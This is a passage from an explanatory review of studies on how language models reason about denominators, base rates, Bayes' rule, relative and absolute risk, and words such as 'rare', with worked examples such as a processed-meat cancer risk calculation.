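All of these models can work out that 5 in 1,000 is 0.5%, but they may often fail to divide unless asked. This would explain the results for DeepSeek V4-Flash, which used the share once it was supplied. GPT-5.5 and Gemini mostly ignored the share even when they were given it, so a missing calculation was not why they punished the partner. Perhaps they treated three complaints as damning in a group of any size, which is a defensible view.

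Even DeepSeek's result has other possible explanations. The model may have calculated the share but treated it as irrelevant until the prompt mentioned it. People usually state a figure because they think it matters, and a model trained on their writing could learn to treat stated figures as relevant. The percentage sentence also puts the total next to the count. A version with "5 of the 1000 participants" and no percentage would show whether that is enough to change the model's choices. Another version could ask the model to calculate the percentage before deciding. If its choices then matched those it makes when the percentage is supplied, the missing step would almost certainly be the division.

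A model in reasoning mode can calculate the percentage itself, but reasoning did not remove the effect of stating it here. DeepSeek V4-Flash has the same parameters in both modes, and adding the percentage raised its giving by 71 points with reasoning off and by 88 with it on. GPT-5.5, which ran in a setup that allowed reasoning, also showed no detectable use of group size when given only counts.

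Evidence on other biases points the same way. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compares reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models from four families on 30 items that test for cognitive biases. The reasoning models were no less biased in any family. Their bias scores were 0.031 higher on average, with a confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the models' answers already leaned away from the typical human bias, which left less for reasoning to correct. The result concerns biases in general, so it doesn't settle whether reasoning helps with denominators.

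Written steps, by contrast, clearly help models convert units and recall facts, but in those tasks the model is told what to produce. In the donation game, it has to notice that a share might be worth calculating, and more room to calculate may not help it notice without a hint in the prompt. As a precaution, a user can ask for the rate explicitly ("how many injuries per 100,000 trips is that?") before asking whether the number is alarming. This is a sensible guess based on the experiments, which did not test it.

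### When a much larger number gets a slightly stronger reaction

A judgement can be out of proportion because a denominator is missing, but also because the reaction to a number grows much more slowly than the number does. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They used the answers to measure how a model translates an amount of money into a reaction, and do not take them as evidence that models have feelings.

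They fitted curves of this form, separately for gains and losses:

strength of rating = β × amount^ρ

An exponent ρ of 1 means that doubling the amount doubles the rating, and an exponent below 1 means that each further pound adds less than the one before. When the nine models trained as assistants rated each sum in a separate prompt, their exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. The largest sum, £12, is 60 times the smallest, but an exponent of 0.3, towards the high end of that range, makes its rating only about 3.4 times as strong (60^0.3). GPT-4o-mini's exponents were at most 0.03, so it rated winning £12 at most about 13% better than winning 20 pence. A standard estimate for people, based on their choices rather than their ratings, is 0.88, which makes the larger sum count about 37 times as much.

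The results changed dramatically when the models could compare sums. Marks and Vollberg tested GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 in three conditions:

| How the models rated the sums | Exponent | Effect of a 60-fold larger sum |
|---|---|---|
| Each in a separate prompt | 0.16–0.20 | 1.9 to 2.3 times as strong |
| One at a time, with earlier ratings in view | 0.34–0.56 | 4 to 10 times |
| All together in one prompt | 0.87–0.98 | 35 to 55 times |

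The same pattern appeared when the models rated percentage changes in the price of a stock, so it isn't limited to sums of money.

Part of the explanation may be how the models used the scale. A prompt that contains only "you win £2" doesn't indicate whether the next sum will be £12 or £12,000, and a rating of +38 leaves little room for anything larger. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings averaged about 38 for gains of up to £2 and were at the top of the scale for gains of £6 or more. When all the sums are in one prompt, a model can spread its ratings over their range. The flat curves may therefore reflect the lack of a reference point rather than an inability to tell how much larger £12 is than 20 pence.

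The models' choices support this interpretation. Marks and Vollberg also asked them to choose between a guaranteed amount and a gamble. Five of the nine, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. They could hardly have done this if they had treated £12 as worth only two or three times as much as 20 pence. The other four were less consistent, and GPT-4o-mini took more than half of the gambles that were worth less than the guaranteed amount.

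A figure in the news usually appears on its own, as in the first condition, so these results are a reason to give a model something to compare it with. They are much weaker evidence of how a model reacts to millions or billions. Extending a curve with an exponent of 0.3 would make a billion pounds feel about eight times as good as a million, but the largest sum in the experiment was £12, and some models had already reached the top of the scale by that amount. Imagining how it would feel to win money is also a different task from judging whether a government programme is expensive, which depends on how many people it serves and what else the government spends.

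## Base rates and Bayes' rule

A doctor reading a patient's test result also has to consider how common the illness is, which is its base rate. Bayes' rule is the formula for combining the two. Recent language models do this very well when the problem is simple and supplies all the information, and they can reason before answering. They have had more trouble with problems that describe a person. Models from 2024 often ignored the base rate in these problems, and some later models seem to ignore the description instead.

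### A positive test for a rare illness

Suppose that 1% of people have an illness, and that a test comes back positive for 90% of people who have it and 9% of people who don't. Out of 1,000 people:

- 10 are ill, and 9 of them test positive.
- 990 are healthy, and about 89 of them test positive.

That makes 98 positive results, 9 of them from people who are ill, so someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of being ill. Counts like these, known as natural frequencies, make the reason easy to see. There are so many healthy people that even a small share of them outnumbers everyone who is ill.

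Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the percentages. Here P(ill | positive) means the probability that a person is ill, given a positive test:

P(ill | positive) = P(positive | ill) × P(ill) / P(positive) = 0.90 × 0.01 / 0.098 ≈ 0.09

The rule is simpler in odds. Before the test, the odds of illness are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A positive result is ten times as likely for an ill person as for a healthy one (90% against 9%), so the odds become 10 to 99, which is again a probability of about 9%. The factor of ten, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence separately from the base rate.

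A manufacturer could fairly call this test "90% accurate", since it gives the right result for about 90% of ill people and 91% of healthy people. But a patient who hears that after a positive result may conclude that the chance of illness is 90%, ten times the true figure. Accuracy is generally a poor guide for rare illnesses, because a useless test that always came back negative would be right for 99% of these people.

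Physicians make this mistake too. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening where the base rate is 1% and the test detects 80% of cancers but also flags 10% of women without cancer. Only about 7% of women with one positive result have cancer, but some physicians put the probability at 80%, the test's detection rate.

The probability that a positive test result is correct depends on the base rate in the group tested. If 10% of the people tested were ill, 90 of 171 positive results would be correct, or 53%. Using the wrong base rate can therefore cause a large error. Among Keough's simulated patients, the depression rate was 18.2%, which would give a probability of 69% after a positive result with a likelihood ratio of ten. The real rate of 7.5% would give 45%.

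### Engineers, lawyers and two ways to go wrong

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a test of base-rate neglect in 1973. Participants read a description of Jack, a careful, ambitious father of four who has no interest in politics and likes carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. They were told that it was drawn at random from a set of descriptions of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and were asked how likely Jack was to be an engineer. In a second version, the set covered 30 engineers and 70 lawyers.

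Neither version has a single correct answer, because nobody has measured how much better the description fits engineers than lawyers. The two answers do have to fit together, though. Suppose the description is three times as likely for an engineer:

| Engineers in the set | Odds before the description | Odds after | Probability that Jack is an engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 7 to 3 | 7 to 1 | 88% |
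| 30 of 100 | 3 to 7 | 9 to 7 | 56% |

By Bayes' rule, the odds should be 5.4 times as high in the version with the high base rate, however strong or weak the description is. Someone who gives the same answer in both versions has a ratio of 1 and has ignored the base rate completely. People usually fall in between. *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li and Rui, 2024) reports that people who read a description typical of one profession gave that profession an average probability of 81% with the high base rate and 67% with the low one, which is an odds ratio of about 2.

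Zhang and Ma included a version of this problem when they had six models play survey respondents. All six gave lower probabilities with 30 engineers than with 70, so none ignored the base rate entirely. But DeepSeek V3-0324, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen 2.5 Max often just gave the stated base rate.

That can also be a mistake, because 30% is right only if the description fits lawyers and engineers equally well. The description mentions that the man spends his free time on mathematical puzzles, which probably fits engineers better. If the description is three times as likely for an engineer, the correct answer is 56%. The ratio between the odds in the two answers would still be 5.4, so a test that looks only at that ratio can't detect the error. As with the tray task, the models may have learned from a famous problem not to forget the base rate, without weighing the details.

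The same doubt affects a result in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025), which asked four large models about Jack 100 times each. It classed every answer from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B as rational, and none from Claude 3 Opus. Most of Claude's answers did not match the typical human error either. Since the problem has no single correct answer, the scores depend heavily on what counts as rational. If answers of 70% and 30% count, a model can get full marks by ignoring Jack's hobbies.

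Bini and colleagues also put both versions in the same prompt, one after the other, which makes the change in the base rate hard to miss. The prompt asked for the probability before a short explanation, so the models answered more or less directly. Claude 3 Opus, like the other three models, was always right on another famous probability problem, about Linda, a former student activist whom many people judge more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That problem tests a different error, the conjunction fallacy, and can be solved without a base rate.

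Across all ten questions about beliefs, advanced models gave rational answers about 41 percentage points more often than their predecessors. Telling the models to think like a rational investor added only about 3 points. All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Bayes' rule or resemblance

In Li and Rui's own experiments, from July and August 2024, models mostly used base rates when a question supplied every number. The five best models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, averaged at least 93% on 13 of 16 such questions.

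The researchers then left out the strength of the evidence. They described Jason, one of 100 professors, and asked for the probability that he taught computer science rather than humanities. In one version, 75 of the professors taught computer science, and in the other, 25 did. The prior odds are 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, so the odds in the two answers should differ by a factor of nine. The table shows GPT-4o's average answers:

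| Description of Jason | 75 in computer science | 25 in computer science | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of neither field | 75% | 25% | 9 |
| Typical of computer science | 78% | 74% | 1.25 |
| Typical of the humanities | 24% | 24% | 1.04 |

With an uninformative description, GPT-4o used the base rate perfectly. With a stereotypical description, it almost ignored the base rate and seems to have judged only how closely Jason resembled a computer scientist. Its two answers about the computer scientist contradict each other because they imply different likelihood ratios for the same description. Moving from 75% to 78% takes a ratio of 1.2, while moving from 25% to 74% takes a ratio of 8.5.

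Five other models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, showed the same weakness. Their ratios for the stereotypical descriptions were between 1.0 and 2.6.

Changing one word fixed the problem in GPT-4o. When Li and Rui asked it to "compute" the probability instead of "indicate" it, it worked through Bayes' rule step by step. Its answers for the typical computer scientist became 95% and 67%, whose odds differ by a factor of about ten. Bayes' rule gives both answers if the description is about six times as likely for a computer scientist. So GPT-4o could judge the strength of the description and apply the rule, but often did neither until it was asked to calculate. Similarly, DeepSeek V4-Flash used the share of participants in the donation game only when it was stated in the prompt.

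More general advice may not help. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy by about 4% on a set of judgement problems. It tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which are all now old. The set mixed base-rate problems with others, such as estimates swayed by an irrelevant number, so the result may not hold for base rates alone.

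### When the model has to supply the base rate

In Li and Rui's hardest test, the models had to recall everything they needed to judge which subject Adam, a graduate student, was studying. The description of him suggested agricultural and veterinary science, a much smaller field than business or computer science.

Asked separately, GPT-4o estimated that about 2% of graduate students were in agricultural and veterinary science, and that the probability of such a description was 81% for a student in that field and 75% for any other student. By these estimates, the description is almost no evidence of a student's field, and Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 2% that the student described is in agricultural and veterinary science. But when the model was asked for that probability directly, its answer was 44%.

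It is unclear which of these numbers is wrong. Going from 2% to 44% would require the description to be nearly 40 times as likely for a student of agriculture as for other students, which is a lot for a few personality traits. But 81% and 75% look too close for a description written to suggest that field. "How likely is this description?" is also a strange question, and the model may have rated how plausible the description sounded instead.

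The base rate that GPT-4o recalled also varied. Li and Rui tried four prompts that put increasing emphasis on Bayes' rule, and GPT-4o calculated step by step only with the last. In those calculations, it gave agricultural and veterinary science a base rate of 10% to 30%, although it had given 2% to 4% when asked separately. Models recall few official statistics reliably, so this error could easily occur outside experiments. Supplying the base rate in the prompt avoids the error.

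Li and Rui suspect that the bias toward resemblance comes from training on human preferences. In this training, a model compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, so it learns which features distinguish the two but not how common each kind of answer is. They did not test this.

### What newer models do, and what reasoning adds

Nobody seems to have repeated the Jason and Adam tests on newer models. The closest recent evidence comes from Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave models a list of invented past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and a known outcome, and asked for the probability of the outcome in a new case. When the cases have no features, the correct answer is the base rate in the list.

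The models also had to make decisions for which the prompt stated the costs. To see what this adds, take the patient with a 9% chance of illness, and suppose that missing the illness costs four times as much as treating a healthy person. On average, treating costs 0.91 × 1 = 0.91 and not treating costs 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, so it is better not to treat. A model that treats the patient loses 0.55, but this could happen for two reasons. It may believe that the chance of illness is 90%, or it may correctly say 9% and treat anyway. Sun and colleagues separate the two:

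total loss = loss from a wrong belief + loss from not acting on the belief

With no features or one, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort had no loss, and neither did Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort. Errors returned with three and five features, mainly because the models' beliefs were wrong. Some of these errors may reflect a reasonable misunderstanding. Only the number of features mattered in the invented data, but a model could assume that each feature had its own effect. When the researchers scored the answers on that assumption, the losses shrank.

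With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 made poor decisions even when given no features, mostly because it didn't act on its own estimates. Even when the prompt stated the probability, it chose the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time. With reasoning on, it reliably chose the matching action. A chatbot that states the right risk may therefore still give the wrong advice if it answers without reasoning first.

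These problems show that the best models have little trouble with simple base rates. Because they use tables rather than descriptions of people, they don't test whether newer models still rely on resemblance.

In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what reasoning improves. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, while the others show red or green equally often. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then guesses which one is biased.

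Each button starts with a probability of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. A red result multiplies a button's odds by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which raises its probability to 37.5%. A green result multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which lowers the probability to about 6%. One green therefore cancels nearly three reds, so a player who only counts reds will often choose the wrong button.

Human players found the biased button about 61% of the time, and GPT-5 mini, the best model, did about as well. To separate mistakes in inference from mistakes in choosing which buttons to press, the researchers calculated how often an ideal Bayesian would have guessed correctly from the results each player had collected. The gap between the player's score and the ideal Bayesian's measures the mistakes in inference, and the gap between the ideal Bayesian's score and a near-optimal player's measures the mistakes in choosing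 buttons.

More reasoning greatly improved the models' inferences, and some models made better inferences than people. The extra reasoning only slightly improved their choice of buttons, and the best quarter of people still chose clearly better than the models. Models with little or no reasoning hardly benefited from longer games, which suggests that they made poor use of the extra evidence.

The researchers described how well each player remembered evidence with a single number, β:

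memory now = (1 − β) × memory before + new evidence

With β at 0, all evidence counts equally. A positive β means early evidence counts less, and a negative β means it counts too much. In one game, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort kept favouring button C after the evidence had shifted to button A, while the same model with high effort switched to A.

All four buttons start out equally likely, so the game tests how models update, not whether they account for unequal base rates. But the weakness in choosing evidence also matters for headline figures, because a model that reasons well from the facts it is given may still fail to look up the base rate.

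### Training on an ideal Bayesian's guesses

Google researchers have tried to teach language models directly how to update their estimates on new evidence. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes a task in which a model has five rounds to learn a simulated traveller's preferences. In each round, the model recommends one of three flights, then finds out which one the traveller chose. A program that applied Bayes' rule to every choice was right 81% of the time by the last round. The language models did considerably worse, and many stopped improving after a single round.

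The researchers then trained Gemma and Qwen models on two kinds of examples. In one, an assistant always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. In the other, the Bayesian program made its best guess, which was often wrong in early rounds.

Surprisingly, the models learned more from the program's guesses than from the correct answers. An assistant that is right in the first round must be using information the model doesn't have, so its answers don't teach the model how to use the evidence. The program bases its guesses on the choices so far, even when those choices reveal little. After training on these guesses, the models made the same recommendation as the program about 80% of the time. They also got better at recommending hotels and online shopping products, neither of which appeared in the training examples.

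This is good evidence that models can learn to update from examples, but the task is to discover someone's preferences and no base rate is given, so the training may not help with Jack or with a medical test. Sun and colleagues also found that rewarding models only for accurate probabilities improved the probabilities but not necessarily the decisions. Rewarding only good decisions had the opposite result. Rewarding both improved both, though the gains depended on using the same question format in training and testing.

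### Condemning someone else for using a base rate

Using a base rate can look like prejudice when it concerns a group of people. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, argue that models use such base rates themselves but condemn others for doing so. They tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old, by repeating experiments that Cao and colleagues had published on people in 2019. In the main experiment, each model went through these steps 840 times:

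1. A man and a woman work for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. The model estimates the chance that the man is the pilot.
2. It learns that the man (or, in half of the sessions, the woman) recently spoke to air traffic control, and revises its estimate.
3. It estimates what share of pilots and of flight attendants speak to air traffic control. (In some sessions this came first.)
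4. After some unrelated questions, it learns that a man and a woman have both performed surgery. It says whether the man is less likely, equally likely or more likely to be a doctor.
5. It rates "Person X", who thinks that the man is more likely to be a doctor, on four scales from 1 to 7.

The models started out believing that the man was more likely to be the pilot, and updated in roughly the way that Bayes' rule requires. They then gave Person X terrible ratings:

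| | Median rating for being intelligent, accurate, fair and just |
|---|---|
| 348 people | 3 to 4 |
| GPT-4o | 2 on every scale |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 on every scale |

Claude rated Person X's statement 1 for fairness and justice every single time, and 1 for accuracy 99.6% of the time.

By the models' own figures, Person X is wrong, which weakens the charge of hypocrisy. In a separate experiment with 420 sessions per model, the models almost always said that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. If that is true and everyone is either a doctor or a nurse, then anyone who has performed surgery must be a doctor, and the base rate for men and women doesn't matter. "Equally likely" is then the right answer, and both models chose it in all 210 sessions of a pilot study.

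How much the base rate matters depends on how many nurses perform surgery. Suppose that the chance of being the doctor is two in three for the man and one in three for the woman before anyone mentions surgery, and that half of doctors operate:

| Share of nurses who perform surgery | Chance that a man who operated is a doctor | Chance that a woman who operated is a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
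| 1% | 99% | 96% |
| 5% | 95% | 83% |

Many of the human participants thought that some nurses perform surgery. Their own estimates therefore gave Person X's judgment some support, so the charge of inconsistency fits them better than it fits the models. The models were not perfectly consistent either, because they sometimes gave a person who had performed surgery less than a 100% chance of being a doctor, which means the base rate could still matter slightly.

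Moral disapproval of stereotyping probably explains some of the harshness. A factual error would justify a low rating for accuracy, but hardly the lowest possible rating for fairness. In another pilot study, the models decided how much money to give Person X. Claude gave 15 cents to a Person X who called the man and woman equally likely to be doctors, and nothing to one who favoured the man. (GPT-4o gave about the same to both.)

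The models also condemned similar statements about butchers, firefighters and construction workers, which people judged less harshly. This is better evidence of moral disapproval, because many people who pour concrete are not construction workers and the base rate should therefore affect the judgment. However, the models never estimated how many people outside these jobs do the same things, so they may have treated the evidence as conclusive here too.

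A better test would keep the reasoning and remove the stereotype. Person X could say that a patient who fell off either a bicycle or an e-scooter was probably on a bicycle, because cyclists make up most of the injured. If a model rated this reasoning highly but gave low ratings to equally sound reasoning about men and women, the stereotype would probably explain the difference. A low rating for accuracy would then be a mistake, but a low rating for fairness might not be, because someone can accept the statistics and still think it unfair to judge a person by their group.

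## Relative risk, absolute risk and words such as "rare"

Health news often reports that something "doubles the risk" of a disease. Like a positive test result, such a figure means little without a base rate, because a tiny risk is still tiny when doubled. Words such as "rare" are ambiguous because regulators, patients and language models attach very different numbers to them.

### Three ways to state the same difference

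Suppose that researchers compare people who take a drug with similar people who don't. They can state the difference in risk in three ways:

relative risk = risk with the drug / risk without it

absolute difference = risk with the drug − risk without it

number needed to harm = 1 / absolute difference

The number needed to harm is how many people would have to take the drug, on average, to cause one extra case. Two invented drugs show how much the relative risk leaves out:

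| | Risk without drug | Risk with drug | Relative risk | Absolute difference | Number needed to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 2 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 | 2 | 0.02 percentage points | 5,000 |
| Drug B | 2 in 10 | 4 in 10 | 2 | 20 percentage points | 5 |

"Doubles the risk" is true of both drugs, but most people would think much harder before taking drug B.

Relative figures are still useful. *Relative risk reduction is not enough*, an October 2026 article about heart and kidney trials, recommends that journals always require the absolute difference, the baseline risk and the period they cover. But it accepts that relative effects carry over better than absolute ones from one population to another. A doctor can estimate what a treatment would do for a particular patient by applying the relative effect from a trial to that patient's baseline risk.

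### An 18% increase from processed meat

In October 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC, 2015) classified processed meat, such as bacon and ham, as carcinogenic to humans, mainly because of strong evidence that it causes bowel cancer. According to its press release (also published by UICC as *IARC Monographs evaluate consumption of red meat and processed meat*, 2015), each 50 g eaten per day increases the risk by 18%.

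About 3.9% of Americans will get bowel cancer at some point in their lives, according to SEER's *Statistics at a Glance*, the US National Cancer Institute's official figures. Applying the 18% to that baseline gives:

- **Risk with 50 g a day:** 3.9% × 1.18 = 4.6%
- **Absolute difference:** 4.6% − 3.9% = 0.7 percentage points
- **Number needed to harm:** 1 / 0.007 ≈ 140

Among 1,000 people, this means 46 cases instead of 39. A reader who mistakenly added 18 percentage points to the baseline would expect 219 cases, overstating the extra risk by a factor of about 26.

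The calculation is rough because it assumes that the 18% applies at every age and uses the average risk, which already includes people who eat bacon every day. If the average American eats 25 g of processed meat a day, somebody who eats none would have a risk of about 3.6%, and eating 50 g a day would raise it to 4.2%. The number needed to harm would then be about 155 instead of 140, and neither figure is much of a reason to change what one eats for breakfast.

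The time period makes a much bigger difference. Doctors diagnose about 37.6 new cases per 100,000 Americans each year, and 18% of that is 6.8. About 14,800 people would therefore have to eat the extra meat for a year to cause one additional case. Both 140 and 14,800 follow from the same relative risk, so a number needed to harm is meaningless without a time period.

The extra cases also add up across a country. SEER projects 158,850 new cases in the United States in 2026. If every American ate another 50 g a day, an 18% increase would eventually add roughly 28,600 cases a year. A health agency can reasonably worry about this even if one bacon eater decides to accept an extra 0.7 percentage points of risk.

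The classification ranks the strength of the evidence that something causes cancer, not the size of the risk. Processed meat is in Group 1, as are tobacco smoking and asbestos. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* explains that Group 1 means there is convincing evidence that something causes cancer. A substance proven to cause one extra cancer per 10 million people would belong in Group 1, while a substance that probably tripled the risk of a common cancer would be in a lower group if the evidence was limited. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) attributes much of the public alarm in 2015 to a failure to make this distinction clear.

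### Does a model ask "18% of what?"

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives a language model only a relative risk and checks whether it asks for the baseline or supplies it. A researcher could easily test this by telling a model that bacon raises the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, asking whether to stop eating it, and checking the reply for a lifetime risk near 4% and an increase near 0.7 percentage points. Current models can easily do the multiplication, but it is less clear that they would do it without being told to, since several models in Wu and Xiao's donation game ignored the size of the group when the prompt gave only a count.

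The closest evidence is *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI* (2025), in which Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues tested how well chatbots explain cancer screening. In mid-2024 they sent 2,160 prompts about mammograms and the PSA test for prostate cancer to GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large, which are all now old. The least informed prompts asked for "the advantage" of a test, better-informed ones asked for a probability, and the most informed asked for an absolute effect. Raters scored the answers on criteria such as whether they gave numbers for benefits and harms and described the quality of the evidence.

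More informed prompts produced much better answers. But even with the best prompts, ChatGPT and Gemini earned less than half of the possible points, and Mistral's model did only somewhat better.

In a second experiment, 300 members of the public wrote their own questions, with a median length of seven words. The answers earned about 17% of the points on one scale and 13% on the other. Scores improved moderately when people were reminded to ask about their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how likely these were.

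These scores also cover matters such as references and conflicts of interest, so they don't measure how often an absolute risk was missing. Many participants asked about screening in general, while much of the second scale concerns the benefits and harms of a specific test. But people who didn't ask for absolute numbers probably rarely got them from models of that generation.

### What models mean by "rare"

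The European Commission recommends fixed meanings for the words drug labels use for how often side effects occur. According to Vanderbilt Health, a side effect is "rare" if it affects no more than 1 person in 1,000, and "very rare" if it affects no more than 1 in 10,000. The limit is 1 in 100 for "uncommon" and 1 in 10 for "common", and anything more frequent is "very common".

Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked four commercial models in March 2025 what such words mean. They sent each model 800 questions written as a patient might write them, covering ten words, mild and severe conditions, and calm and anxious wording. In a second experiment, they instructed the models to answer with a single probability. The table shows how often each model gave no number in the first experiment, and what "rare" and "common"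 meant in the second when the condition was mild and the wording calm:

| | Gave no number | "Rare" | "Common" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 4.9% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 6.0% | 65.5% |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 1.6% | 24.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 4.2% | 16.5% |
| People | | 10.0% | 58.7% |
| European Commission | | 0.01–0.1% | 1–10% |

The figures for people come from *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021), a review of earlier studies.

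On average, the models took "rare" to mean 4.2%, or 42 in 1,000. The official maximum is 0.1%, and the popular estimate is 10%. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the models' readings are closer to those of ordinary people than to the official ones. This is true for "rare" if the figures are compared as ratios, since 4.2% is 42 times the official maximum and a little under half of the popular estimate. In percentage points, 4.2% is slightly nearer to the official maximum, but ratios are the better guide for small risks. Claude's reading of "common" is an exception, since 16.5% is nearer to the official maximum of 10% on either scale.

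Patients were less likely to get a number when their wording was anxious or their condition was severe. Anxious wording multiplied the odds of an answer with no number by 4.6, and a severe condition by 3.3. When the wording was anxious, ChatGPT-4o gave no number 98.5% of the time.

A model that puts "rare" at 4% may not have learned the European definition, or it may have learned it but answered with the everyday meaning. The everyday meaning would be reasonable if a neighbour had used the word, but it would be misleading for a drug leaflet. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and all four models are now old.

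People make the same mistake with leaflets, and giving them numbers helps. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a review from October 2026, describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "rare" estimated its probability at 18.0% on average, compared with 2.1% for those who read the equivalent number. The second estimate is much closer to the official range, though still far above it. A chatbot that explains a leaflet should therefore probably give "up to 1 in 1,000" with the word "rare" or instead of it.

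### Choosing a word for a probability

A model may also have to describe a number in words. In July 2026, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested nine models on this. Seven were open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4.

The researchers invented 100 forecasts, each a list of 100 probabilities, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, scattered around a central value. The central values ran from 5% to 95%, and some lists were more spread out than others. For each forecast, a model chose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the certainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". They told the model to reply with only the chosen words. They presented the forecasts in six contexts, including floods, cancer and restaurant recommendations, at ten temperatures, and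 repeated everything ten times.

A model is consistent if it chooses the same phrase whenever it sees the same forecast. It is calibrated, in the paper's definition, if its phrase "accurately reflects the magnitude of a known numerical quantity". The calibration score compares pairs of forecasts that received different phrases, and measures how often the phrase implying a higher probability went to the higher number. The score is then reduced if the model left any phrases unused. If a model called everything below 50% "unlikely" and everything above it "likely", it would order every such pair correctly but use only two of the seven phrases. One version of the penalty would lower its score from 1 to √(2/7), or 0.53.

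Most models were fairly consistent, and GPT-5.4 was perfectly so. Calibration was much worse:

| | Likelihood | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Best of the other seven | 0.70 | below 0.40 |

The models scored no better when they were given the central value and a measure of certainty than when they had to work these out from the list. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in choosing the phrase.

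Because the score depends on order, a model could score well even if every phrase it used was too strong. For example, it could call 45% "very likely" without lowering its score, as long as it kept "virtually certain" for higher values. The researchers therefore also compared the phrases with the ranges that experts assign to them. GPT-5.4's phrases were off by 8 percentage points on average, compared with 24 to 41 points for the other models, which tended to overstate the likelihood.

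The low scores for certainty make the models look worse than they are. Even the most spread-out forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" described none of them well, but a model that avoided the phrase still lost points. When the researchers scored certainty by the actual spread of each forecast, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still well below its score for likelihood.

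The lowest probability in the test was 5%, which is 50 times the official maximum for "rare". GPT-5.4's excellent score for likelihood therefore doesn't show that it would choose a suitable phrase for a risk of 1 in 1,000, let alone for 3 injuries per 100,000 trips.

### An 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of failure

The wording of a number can also change the advice a model gives. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, in which somebody has to decide whether to take a risk. One version gave the chance of success, such as 80%, and another gave the chance of not succeeding, 20%. In October 2026 or shortly before, seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain", with a short explanation.

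The answer changed in 32.4% of cases. It went all the way from "yes" to "no", or the reverse, in only 0.63%. Usually the loss wording turned "uncertain" into "no" or "yes" into "uncertain", and these two shifts made up 92% of all changes. Models differed a lot:

| Model | Advice changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
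| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |

Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and gave each version to three of the models three times. Answers disagreed 7.1% of the time when the wording was the same and 34.3% of the time when it differed, so chance explains only a small part of the effect.

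The underlying effect of loss wording may be modest. The models also rated the risk of each action from 1 to 5, and loss wording raised the rating by only 0.29 points on average, with the largest effect when the chance of success was 20%. Many of the scenarios may have been close calls, in which a small shift is enough to change an answer from "uncertain" to "no".

Stating both probabilities almost removed the shift. When the prompts used a common format, "80% chance of success, 20% chance of failure", the three models changed their advice in 6.7% of cases, down from 34.2%. That is about as often as their advice varied when the same prompt was repeated. This is not very surprising, because the two versions of the prompt then present the same numbers in the same way, but a chatbot could apply the remedy automatically. Telling the models to work out the other probability themselves helped less,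 and their advice still changed in 22.8% of cases.

None of this shows which advice was better. The scenarios rarely include how much the person stands to gain or lose, so "uncertain" may often be the right answer to both versions.

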